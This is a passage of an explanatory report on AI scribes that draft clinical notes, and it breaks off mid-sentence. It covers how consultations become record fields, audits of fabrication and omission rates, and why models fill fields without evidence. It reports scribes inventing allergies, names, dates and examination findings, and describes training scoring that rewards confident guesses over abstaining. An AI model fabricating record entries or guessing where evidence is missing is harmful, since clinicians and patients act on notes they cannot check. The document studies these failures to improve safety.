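# Grounding AI-written clinical notes in evidence: when to assert, flag or leave a field empty

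## How does a consultation become fields in a medical record?

A clinical note is the written account of a meeting between a patient and a clinician. Other clinicians use it to decide on treatment, billing staff use it to prepare claims, and software searches it. An AI scribe records the consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or medical coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

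Older dictation software transcribed a note that the clinician composed aloud. An AI scribe works from a conversation that nobody phrased as a note, so it has to select, condense and rearrange what was said.

### From speech to a signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a sequence of stages that products share, though they differ in detail. Each stage works only on the output of the one before. First, a microphone, often in a smartphone or laptop, picks up the sound, and the device converts it into numbers. Anything nobody says aloud is lost at this point, including gestures, findings the clinician sees but doesn't mention, and unspoken reasoning.

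Automatic speech recognition then converts the signal into text. Where the sound is unclear and several wordings may fit, the software picks a likely one based on the signal and the patterns in its training data. Accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 26 percent for OpenAI's Whisper model on 32 recordings of mock consultations. Supplying the model with 200 characteristic terms from other transcripts in the same collection reduced the rate to 21 percent. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives a rate of around 6 percent for professional human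 transcribers.

An average of this kind doesn't show which words were wrong. O'Kane and colleagues describe a system that recorded an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes. They also report that speech recognition software often omits "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" or transcribes them incorrectly, though either sound may be the patient's whole answer to a question.

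Further processing splits the transcript by speaker and labels each one. A wrong label changes the meaning even though the words stay the same. A clinician's question can become a patient's report, Kuhn notes, and a relative's illness can become the patient's own.

The transcript then goes to a large language model, a program trained on large quantities of text to predict the next word. The model also receives instructions, usually including a template of headings, and in some products material from the patient's existing record. Morse and colleagues, all employees of the US telehealth company Included Health, describe how their own scribe software does this. It sends the transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o three times in parallel, with separate instructions for the current complaint, for earlier visits and vital signs, and for the assessment and plan. It then sends each piece of the note back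 to the model with a prompt to verify it, and joins the results. The median wait is 14.4 seconds. The company does not use AI for the section on examination findings.

The AI scribing tool produces a draft. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before anyone acts on it. The clinician edits and signs the text, and is then responsible for its content. Kuhn warns that language models produce fluent text whether or not the content is right, and that a draft that reads as though a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny it needs.

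### Prose, headings and codes

The simplest note is free prose, but most notes divide the prose under headings, and the most common scheme is SOAP. According to StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, Subjective holds what the patient reports, Objective holds measurements, examination findings and test results, Assessment holds the clinician's interpretation, and Plan holds what happens next. For example, "stomach pain" is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while "abdominal tenderness to palpation" is a sign the clinician found by pressing and belongs under Objective.

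The heading above a sentence affects what the sentence means. Readers assume that anything under Objective was observed or measured by a clinician, so if the software files a patient's remark there, the note falsely records an examination finding, even if the remark is true.

A coded entry is more rigid. Health services in England use SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that gives each clinical concept a number; a heart attack is 22298006, whichever synonym the clinician typed. Software uses the codes to find patients, trigger warnings and transfer records. NHS England's *Clinical coding* (2023) describes an entry in which someone selected the code for type 2 diabetes and then changed its meaning in the free text alongside. A person reading the entry would see the qualification, but a computer reads only the code and would identify the patient as diabetic.

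Hospital nurses chart in flowsheets, large tables in which a row may accept only a number or an item from a fixed list. The Microsoft paper *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works with hospital schemas of hundreds to thousands of rows. The system splits a nurse's dictation into segments, retrieves the rows closest in meaning to each segment, and has a language model extract the value and convert it into a form the row accepts. Below, *field* means any slot in the record that expects a value, whether a coded row like these or a heading such as "Allergies" with prose beneath it.

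Scribes can also draft orders for drugs and tests. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to extract these orders from transcripts. Each order has a description, a type, a reason, and the numbers of the transcript turns it came from. In the paper's worked example, a doctor wants to start the patient on Lasix, a diuretic, at 40 milligrams a day, and the resulting order lists turns 126 and 127 as its source. The doctor also says to continue omeprazole, but this produces no order because the task's rules exclude existing prescriptions that the doctor does not explicitly renew.

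### What happens to the note afterwards

After the visit, medical coders read the note and assign the standard codes for the insurance claim. GAO reports that newer AI tools can assign them without a human coder. Prescribers also rely on the record. The NHS's *Core Information Standard* calls for the substances that cause a patient's allergies to be coded so that prescribing is safe.

Clinicians also copy old notes into new ones. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,127 progress notes from one US intensive care unit and found that half the text in notes by residents, who are doctors in training, was copied. It compared the copied passages in 173 of those notes with drug charts, laboratory results and other primary records, and found at least one error in 86 percent of the notes. Some passages were out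 of date, such as one about stopping a drug that staff had since restarted. The notes date from 2017 to 2022 and the study was not about AI scribes, but clinicians can copy a scribe's false entry into later notes in the same way.

Someone who reads the note later may have no recording or transcript to compare it with. Included Health does not retain its transcripts, and GAO warns that some other tools may not store recordings or transcripts either.

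### An invented telephone call

In this fictional consultation, a patient telephones a general practice about chest discomfort. The scribe receives only the audio, with no patient record and no date for the call. The patient says the pain began "yesterday" and, when asked, says they are not breathless. The clinician asks about allergies, but noise on the line covers the reply and the conversation moves on. Nobody mentions smoking. The clinician says they would normally examine the patient now but cannot by telephone. They explain that reception will ring to arrange an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They suggest ibuprofen for the pain, then correct themselves and recommend paracetamol instead.

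The *source* is the material the note should be based on. Here that is the audio and its transcript, but elsewhere it also includes any patient record supplied to the scribe. An *evidence span* is the exact passage in the source that someone could cite as support for an entry, such as the word "yesterday" for the onset of the pain. *Provenance* is the recorded link from the entry to that span, such as the turn numbers in the order-extraction task.

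An entry is *supported* if a careful reader would accept it based on the source alone. "No breathlessness" is supported because the patient said so, and the symptom is *explicitly absent*. The source does not establish whether the patient smokes, so smoking status is *unknown*, and "non-smoker" would be unsupported even if it were true.

A *fabrication* is an entry with no basis in the source. It is one kind of *commission error*, which is any wrong content in the note, whether the software invented it or altered something real. An *omission* is a relevant fact that the source establishes but the note lacks. Published studies categorize errors differently. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) sorts them into omissions, additions, wrong outputs, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Many papers use "hallucination" to mean fabrication, but some use it more broadly.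 *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to any generated content that the transcript doesn't support, including altered facts.

When a system lacks enough evidence for a value, it can abstain, flag or do both. *Abstention* is deciding not to give a value. A *flag* marks an entry, or a possible gap, for the clinician to check before signing. If the system abstains without flagging, the clinician sees only an empty field.

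Here are two drafts of the call, field by field.

| Field | In the call | Fluent draft | Draft that asserts only what was said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | "Yesterday" | 9 March 2026, mid-morning | "Yesterday" (patient's word) |
| Breathlessness | Patient denies it | No breathlessness | No breathlessness |
| Allergies | Clinician asks; reply inaudible | No known allergies | No value. Flag: reply inaudible, ask again |
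| Smoking | Nobody mentions it | Non-smoker | No value: not discussed |
| Examination | Impossible by telephone | Comfortable at rest, chest clear | Not done: telephone call |
| ECG | Reception still to arrange it | ECG performed today | Reception to arrange |
| Medication | Ibuprofen, then paracetamol instead | Ibuprofen for pain | Paracetamol for pain |

The fluent draft gets one field in seven right, but it looks more finished. Its allergy entry, "No known allergies", is a claim about the patient that the next prescriber may act on, though it is easy to mistake for a harmless blank. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports a simulated medication history in which an allergy to prawns was recorded as "nil known".

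Commercial scribes have made mistakes similar to nearly all of these. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products. Their lead author works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. In one consultation about chest pain, the reply to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could keep aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack. Pain that "started yesterday" was recorded as starting on August 9, 2026. An ECG that reception had still to arrange was recorded as performed in clinic that day. Two of the three products wrote examination findings into notes of telephone calls. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint and then immediately switched to a wrist brace, notes from two products recorded the splint as applied.

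The test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the products received no patient records and no consultation dates beyond what their own applications supplied. A scribe given the date of the call can legitimately work out when "yesterday" was, but no added context would justify recording an examination that never took place.

The medication line in the fluent draft confidently lists ibuprofen, which is false, and omits paracetamol, which is true. A system that records only what it has firm evidence for will tend to make fewer false entries, but it may omit more true ones. A clinician can compare a false entry with the recording because it is on the page. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission leaves no text to point at. The clinician therefore has to remember the missing fact or go back to the source. If the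 draft leaves out the ECG, the rest of the note reads just as well, and reception may never book the test.

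## How often do AI-written notes invent facts or leave them out?

Auditors of AI scribes have reported errors in as few as 6 percent of notes and as many as 97 percent, both in 2026. The products differ, but much of the gap comes from how the auditors counted errors. The audit by Fox and colleagues, which supplied several of the mistakes described above, is the best place to start because they also measured how much their own method contributed to their result. They sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that notes need evaluating, but they tested no product of their own and have published their prompts and every error they counted.

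### A census of three products

Of the 142 consultations in the census, 57 are UK primary care appointments between real clinicians and actors, and 45 are simulated US outpatient visits. Both sets come from public research collections. The census researchers wrote the other 40 scripts and planted documentation traps in 30 of them. Two of the products, Scribes B and C, each produced one note per consultation from replayed audio. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation from the transcript, each in a different template. One consultation lacks notes from two of the products, which leaves 565 notes. Most date from August 2026 and the rest from June.

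Claude Opus 5 looked for errors by reading every note against its transcript twelve times. On each of the first eleven passes it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and on the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then separately tried to refute each of the 5,898, with instructions to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible. A candidate counted as verified if both models upheld it, and when they disagreed a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. Of the 5,898 candidates, 618 were verified, or about one in ten.

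At least one verified error appears in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The 618 findings overlap because several passes could report the same mistake, and they represent an estimated 265 distinct errors. The planted traps did not raise the rate, as verified errors appeared in 18.3 percent of notes from the trap scripts and 43.4 percent of notes from the UK appointments.

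Two clinicians checked samples of the output without knowing what the models had decided. Fox, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the study also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated as important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors too. The models may have rejected many real errors, in which case 31.3 percent is too low by ordinary clinical standards. Or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a supposed error, as these two rejected only one of the 46 items. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

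The rates for the three products were 21.3, 40.4 and 42.3 percent. The census does not rank them, partly because Scribe A received text while the others received audio. It also has no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so it cannot show whether the products do worse than clinicians.

### What the products got wrong

The authors grouped the verified findings by similarity. The table lists the five largest groups and the small one that contains the thumb splint.

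| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Stated diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
| Relative timing turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| Examination findings from a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |
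| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A, B |

The allergy and medication group contains both omissions and incorrect entries. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. A third note recorded half the paracetamol dose the clinician had specified, listing 500 mg up to four times daily instead of up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day.

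When the recording obscured a patient's name, or nobody stated the patient's sex, the products sometimes made one up. A man who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman", and a patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A product connected to the patient's record would already have the name and sex, but it could still invent details that the record doesn't contain. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products flagged an unknown instead, so a rate can't be calculated from these cases.

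Only Scribe A left out diagnoses, and it did so with both of its templates. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so a later reader would see a plan with no reason for it.

The fourth group includes the onset date of August 9, 2026, for pain that began "yesterday". The reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 findings in this group as highly important. A separate group of 21 findings, from two consultations, is harder to excuse because the notes changed "last December" to December 2025, a year that the patient never gave and that did not fit their stated age.

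The examination group includes a telephone call in which the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. It is not known how many of the 142 consultations were remote, so this group has a count but no rate.

The thumb splint accounts for only about two distinct errors, but it fits no category in the published classifications that the authors used. The product recorded a withdrawn proposal as treatment. This was not an invention, because the clinician did mention the splint, and it did not turn a "no" into a "yes". Checking only whether the words occur in the transcript would not catch the error.

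Invented identities and calendar dates are the errors most likely to result from the test conditions, because the products had no patient records. Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of affected notes from 31.3 to 27.3 percent, and excluding the dates as well lowers it to 24.8 percent. These two groups make up more than a fifth of all findings, but only 37 of the 177 affected notes had no other findings. The authors warn against treating 24.8 percent as the rate for a product connected to patient records, because a record might not prevent every error in these two groups and might prevent some in the others.

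### Audits in which people looked for the errors

Earlier audits relied on human readers, who mostly found omissions. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the physician's part and a researcher read the patient's, and one of two commercial products drafted a note from each reading. The residents found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, and 70 percent of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's. Irrelevant or misplaced text accounted for a quarter of the second product's errors.

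Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial products and a free one. They ran the tests between December 2024 and February 2025, in a quiet room, with the phone about a foot from the speaker. They checked each note against a list of key facts it should contain. On average, 26.3 percent of these facts were missing or wrong. The rate was 46.1 percent for the free product and ranged from 16.7 to 23.3 percent for the commercial products. Omissions made up 76.3 percent of the errors.

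The products also failed on different facts. All five reported the same fact correctly only 35.8 percent of the time, and all five got it wrong or left it out 4.3 percent of the time. A hospital that knows one product's weaknesses therefore can't assume that another has the same ones.

Anderson and colleagues rated the harm that each error might cause if nobody corrected it. Two products left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. The researchers judged only one error potentially fatal. In that case, a clinician treating pneumonia with sepsis planned immediate admission and named an antibiotic and a dose, but according to the free product's note, the clinician would consider admission and would start antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

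Both of these studies used scripted or simulated visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on real visits at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered for a pilot used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of their own drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 18 percent of these drafts, invented content in 11.5 percent, and content that had been discussed but was wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 percent. Some drafts had more than one of these problems, and about two-thirds had none. In 5.3 percent, the physicians saw an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

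The physicians in this pilot worked largely from memory. A physician who has forgotten a detail is unlikely to report it as missing, so the figure for omissions is probably too low.

The pilot also suggests that inventions, though rarer, are individually more dangerous. Physicians gave a serious rating to 9 of the 41 drafts with invented content and to 7 of the 64 with omissions. These numbers are small, but Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had 50 doctors compare 450 notes with their transcripts sentence by sentence. The doctors found no basis in the transcript for 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) and marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent) as relevant but missing from the note. They judged that 44 percent of the inventions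 could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. Omissions still accounted for more of the serious errors, 286 against 84, because they were so much more numerous.

Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, and some of the instructions they tested came from that product. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their rates are a poor guide to what current products do.

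### Comparisons with notes written by clinicians

Clinicians also make mistakes in their notes, so an AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. All of them have worked for Suki AI, whose scribe they tested. They used the scribe to generate a note from each of 97 recordings of outpatient visits from October 2024, and had a specialist physician write another from the same recording. Two reviewers rated each pair without knowing which note was which. The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes, but they still preferred the AI note more often, by 47 percent to 39 percent.

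The 20 percent figure for physicians is surprisingly high. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracy was due to hallucinated content, and they may have ticked "yes" for ordinary mistakes or for inferences that a colleague would accept. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that Suki's own researchers reviewed a range of frameworks for judging notes and concluded that even the newer ones have low reliability.

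A study by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration favoured human note-takers more clearly. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher for all five visits. The recordings were harder than those in the other audits. NEJM Clinician notes that two included accented speech. The gap was widest for a case of back pain with background noise, where people averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes averaged 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. The gap was smaller when patient and clinician wore masks, at 42.2 against 34.8.

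These scores measure overall quality, not the number of errors. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* reports that AI notes trailed human notes most on thoroughness, which suggests that missing content was a large part of the problem. Palm's reviewers, however, rated the AI notes as more thorough than the physicians'. Suki's team had excluded recordings with very poor audio, which may explain part of the difference.

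In both studies, the people writing notes worked from a recording of a visit they had not attended, which is not how clinicians normally write notes. A clinician writing from memory at the end of a busy day may do worse, or may do better because they saw the patient.

The newest comparison, a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), covers AI and clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations across five countries. All of the researchers are affiliated with the vendor whose scribe they evaluated. According to Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of the same notes.

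### Why the figures disagree

| Audit | Who or what judged | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Language models, strict instructions | Notes with a verified error | 31.3% |
| Bergman and colleagues | Automated reviewer; clinicians | Notes with an error | 24.4%; 6.2% |
| *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* | Residents who had read the script aloud | Notes with an error | 70% |
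| Taylor | The physician who saw the patient | Notes with any reported problem | 32% |
| Palm and colleagues | Blinded reviewers | Notes with a hallucination | 31% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Researchers with a list of key facts | Key facts missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Pairs of doctors | Note sentences with no basis | 1.47% |

Reported rates differ partly because some studies count sentences and others count notes, and a rate per sentence can be much lower than a rate per note for the same documents. In the Tortus study, 191 sentences (1.47 percent) were invented, and the notes averaged about 29 sentences. If the invented sentences had fallen at random, about 35 percent of the notes would have contained at least one. The real share was probably lower, because 54 of the 191 came from one of the 18 set-ups that the team tried. Kornblith (2025), another study of the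 now-outdated GPT-4, counted by document and reported invented content in 42 percent of 100 summaries of emergency visits.

The measured error rate also depends on who or what checks the notes. Bergman's clinicians found errors in about a quarter as many notes as the automated reviewer did. In a related study by Bergman's group, also cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results also differ between language models. In a sample of 115 notes from the census, with the same candidate errors and the same strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 alone verified at least one error in 27.8 percent of notes, compared with 54.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

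Errors also depend on what information the product receives. A patient record can supply a name or a date of birth, and video can capture facts that a microphone misses. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that received both video and sound from simulated medication histories. It made 46 errors in 2,160 data points, of which only 10 were omissions and 36 were commission errors, including nine wrong dates of birth. The mix would have been very different if the scribe had received only sound.

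The largest measured effect, however, comes from the review standard, meaning how serious or certain an error must be to count. Fox and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5 review again the 1,295 candidate errors from their sample of 115 notes. They kept the note, transcript and settings the same for each candidate and changed only the instruction. Under the original instruction, the model had to refute the candidate if it could and reject it when uncertain. Under the new one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

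The model verified 9.3 percent of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under the lenient one, including every candidate it had upheld under the strict one. The share of notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8 to 96.5 percent. Adding the second model and the tiebreaker to the strict review changed the share of verified candidates by only one percentage point.

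Text under the wrong heading shows how much error rates depend on the standard reviewers apply. In the sample, the strict panel verified 4.3 percent of these candidate errors and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5 percent. A misplaced sentence can be true and still need moving, so reviewers can disagree about whether it counts as an error. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), a vendor's research team, saw a similar shift when they accepted reasonable clinical inference as support, which cut their flagged rate from 35.2 to 9.1 percent.

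None of these standards gives the true error rate. A strict count is useful for finding mistakes that almost nobody would defend, and a lenient one is closer to what a careful colleague might send back. A hospital that compares figures from two vendors without knowing the standard behind each learns very little about which product is safer. For the same reason, the audits don't show whether scribes have improved. The census tested products about two years newer than those in the California pilot and reported a nearly identical share of affected notes, but the two teams counted errors too differently for the match to mean much.

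### How much of the problem is omission?

In the human audits, omissions make up 54 to 86 percent of all errors. The 86 percent figure comes from Kernberg and colleagues (2024), who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe. In the census, omissions account for only 23.1 percent of verified findings, behind wrong content at 33.5 percent and added content at 29.3 percent.

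Fox and colleagues attribute much of this gap to their strict review. The panel verified 24.6 percent of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1 percent of those from the search for omissions. A model can check whether a drug name appears in the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement, and the panel was told to reject anything debatable. They also had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions. It attributed 17 of the rejections to the fact being immaterial and 10 to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A human auditor who looked only in the section where the fact belonged might have counted those 10 as omissions.

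Strictness can't explain the whole gap, though. Omissions made up only 31.1 percent of the candidates in the sample, and only 28.2 percent of verified findings even under the lenient instruction. Most of the difference must therefore arise before verification, either in the notes themselves or in the search for errors. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for missing facts in general, while most of the others looked for errors in what the notes said. The same researchers found on a separate benchmark that language models are also poor at detecting what a note lacks, so the search may have missed many omissions.

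The human audits may have the opposite bias, catching omissions more readily than inventions. Anderson's team worked from a list of facts that each note should contain, which makes a missing fact easy to see but may offer nothing to check an invented one against. The residents in the study by Biro and colleagues had just read the whole conversation aloud, which probably helped them notice omissions.

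The gap is smaller when measured as the share of notes affected. In the census, 15.4 percent of notes had at least one verified omission, and the California physicians reported omissions in 18 percent of theirs. Both figures are probably too low, because the models used in the census rejected anything debatable and the physicians relied on memory.

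## Why does a model fill a field it has no evidence for?

In the invented telephone call, noise covers the patient's answer about allergies, and the fluent draft records "No known allergies". Such an entry could have several causes. Training may reward guesses, the template may require a value, or normal findings may be so common in medical notes that guessing one is likely to be right. The transcript may also be wrong, or the model may record something people only discussed as if it had happened. Audits of commercial scribes can't separate these causes because they compare the finished note with the conversation, without examining the steps in between. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on language models outside the clinic, and it is much stronger for some causes than for others.

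### Guessing scores better than leaving a blank

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often by scoring its answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring encourages guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so any chance of being right makes it a better choice than "I don't know", which scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

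Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors. They would include a confidence threshold *t* in each test's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

If 60 percent of a practice's patients have no allergies, a model that writes "No known allergies" when there is no answer about allergies will be right 60 percent of the time.

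| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the guess | Score of a blank | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | Blank |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 | Blank |

(The paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, but it is less certain how far such scoring has shaped the models inside AI scribes. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with invented content. A benchmark only affects a model if developers tune the model to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, but they did not measure the effect.

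Training experiments come closer to showing cause. In *KARL* (2026), models rewarded only for correct answers became more accurate but stopped abstaining. When models earned one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error, they often abstained on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Scoring can make a model start or stop guessing, but neither experiment trained a model to write clinical notes.

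Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained only to predict text will get some arbitrary facts wrong before any of this scoring begins, even if its training text is free of errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This explains invented birthdays better than invented allergies, because a patient's reply in today's consultation could not have been in the training text.

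### Fields that must have a value

Software often has a language model answer in JSON, a text format with a named field for each value. A schema specifies which fields must be present and what each may contain. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on questions that the input did not answer, using the same questions with three answer formats: free prose, a schema with a value for "no evidence", and a schema with required fields and no such value. With the third format, all nine open-weight models and GPT-5.5 invented a value every time. A prompt instruction meant to prevent this made no difference for four of the six models tested with it.

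The 100 percent figure reflects the form more than the models. If a required field accepts only items from a fixed list of sentiments, and the text expresses none, every permitted entry is false. GPT-5.5 filled a field of this kind in 20 out of 20 trials. When a required field asked for customer quotes and accepted free text, the model invented no quotes in 20 trials and wrote a disclaimer instead. In a medical record, the risk would therefore be greater in coded fields and flowsheet rows with fixed lists than under prose headings, where the model can write "not discussed".

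Some prompts ask for a made-up value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes a prompt that tells the model to fill any required field it can't extract with the schema's default or, if the field has a fixed list, the first item. The model may enter a null value only if the schema allows one. This keeps the output valid, but if the list for a smoking field began with "never smoked", a patient could be recorded as a non-smoker when nobody had mentioned smoking.

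A format check won't catch such an entry. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models whose output matched the required structure more than 97 percent of the time still got 17 to 31 percent of the values wrong. Those errors had many causes, and missing evidence was not necessarily the main one.

There is less clinical evidence. The smart-glasses scribe in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* could mark an item as missing. When the researchers reran their 100 test recordings with sound alone, the scribe could no longer see the medicine packets, and its accuracy on strength and form fell from 97 to 28 percent. It wrongly marked 358 items as missing but entered only 52 incorrect values. This suggests that a model will use an "unknown" option if it has one, but the researchers did not test a version without the option.

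Headings may have a similar effect. An empty "Examination" heading may lead the model to fill it, which would explain why two products in the census wrote examination findings for telephone calls. Nobody has tested this by removing the heading from those products. In the census's only comparison of templates, Scribe A's two templates produced nearly the same number of verified findings per note (0.45 and 0.46), but the comparison was not designed to test the effect of an examination heading.

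### Normal findings are likely words

Most examinations find little wrong, so notes contain phrases such as "chest clear" far more often than descriptions of any particular abnormality. A model that predicts the next word is therefore likely to follow an examination heading with a normal finding, whether or not anyone listened to the patient's chest.

A model's tendency to fill a field without evidence follows from how it works, but the evidence that this tendency causes errors in real notes is circumstantial. Fox and colleagues found 16 false denials of swelling or redness, from four consultations. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient had neither. Another group of 20 findings includes negative answers to questions that nobody asked. The smart-glasses scribe once gave pain as the reason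 for a medicine, although nobody mentioned pain in the recording.

A tendency to write what is usual can't explain other inventions, such as an aspirin allergy, which most patients don't have, or a person named Gemzar. It also can't explain the temperature of 13.7°C that one note in the census listed among the vital signs, a corrupted version of a reading the patient had taken at home. None of the audits directly tested whether models invent each finding in proportion to how often it appears in real notes.

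If this explanation is right, though, many of the invented findings will be true. A patient whose chest nobody examined probably has a clear chest, so an invented entry of "chest clear" is hard to recognise as an error. It could still mislead a later clinician who needs to know whether anyone checked.

### Misheard words arrive as clean text

A word that the speech recogniser got wrong looks like any other word in the transcript, so the language model can summarise the transcript faithfully and still write a false note.

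*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes some absurd results from using a scribe at a hospital in Amsterdam. The scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch sentence meaning "patient reports no fun", and pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, into the word for plant care. A clinician who reads the note will probably notice these errors. The census contains one that is harder to notice, in which Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine, because either could plausibly appear in a patient's notes.

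Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how much such errors matter. They added background noise to 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours of audio. They transcribed the clean and noisy versions with the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 and passed each transcript to the same language model with the same settings. Because only the noise differed, they could attribute any change in the output to it.

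Steady background noise, such as traffic, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe outputs, which had been 13.6 percent for the clean recordings. An output counted as unsafe if a judging model found a high-risk departure from a list of facts that physicians had checked. The word error rate barely moved because the damage often came down to a word or two:

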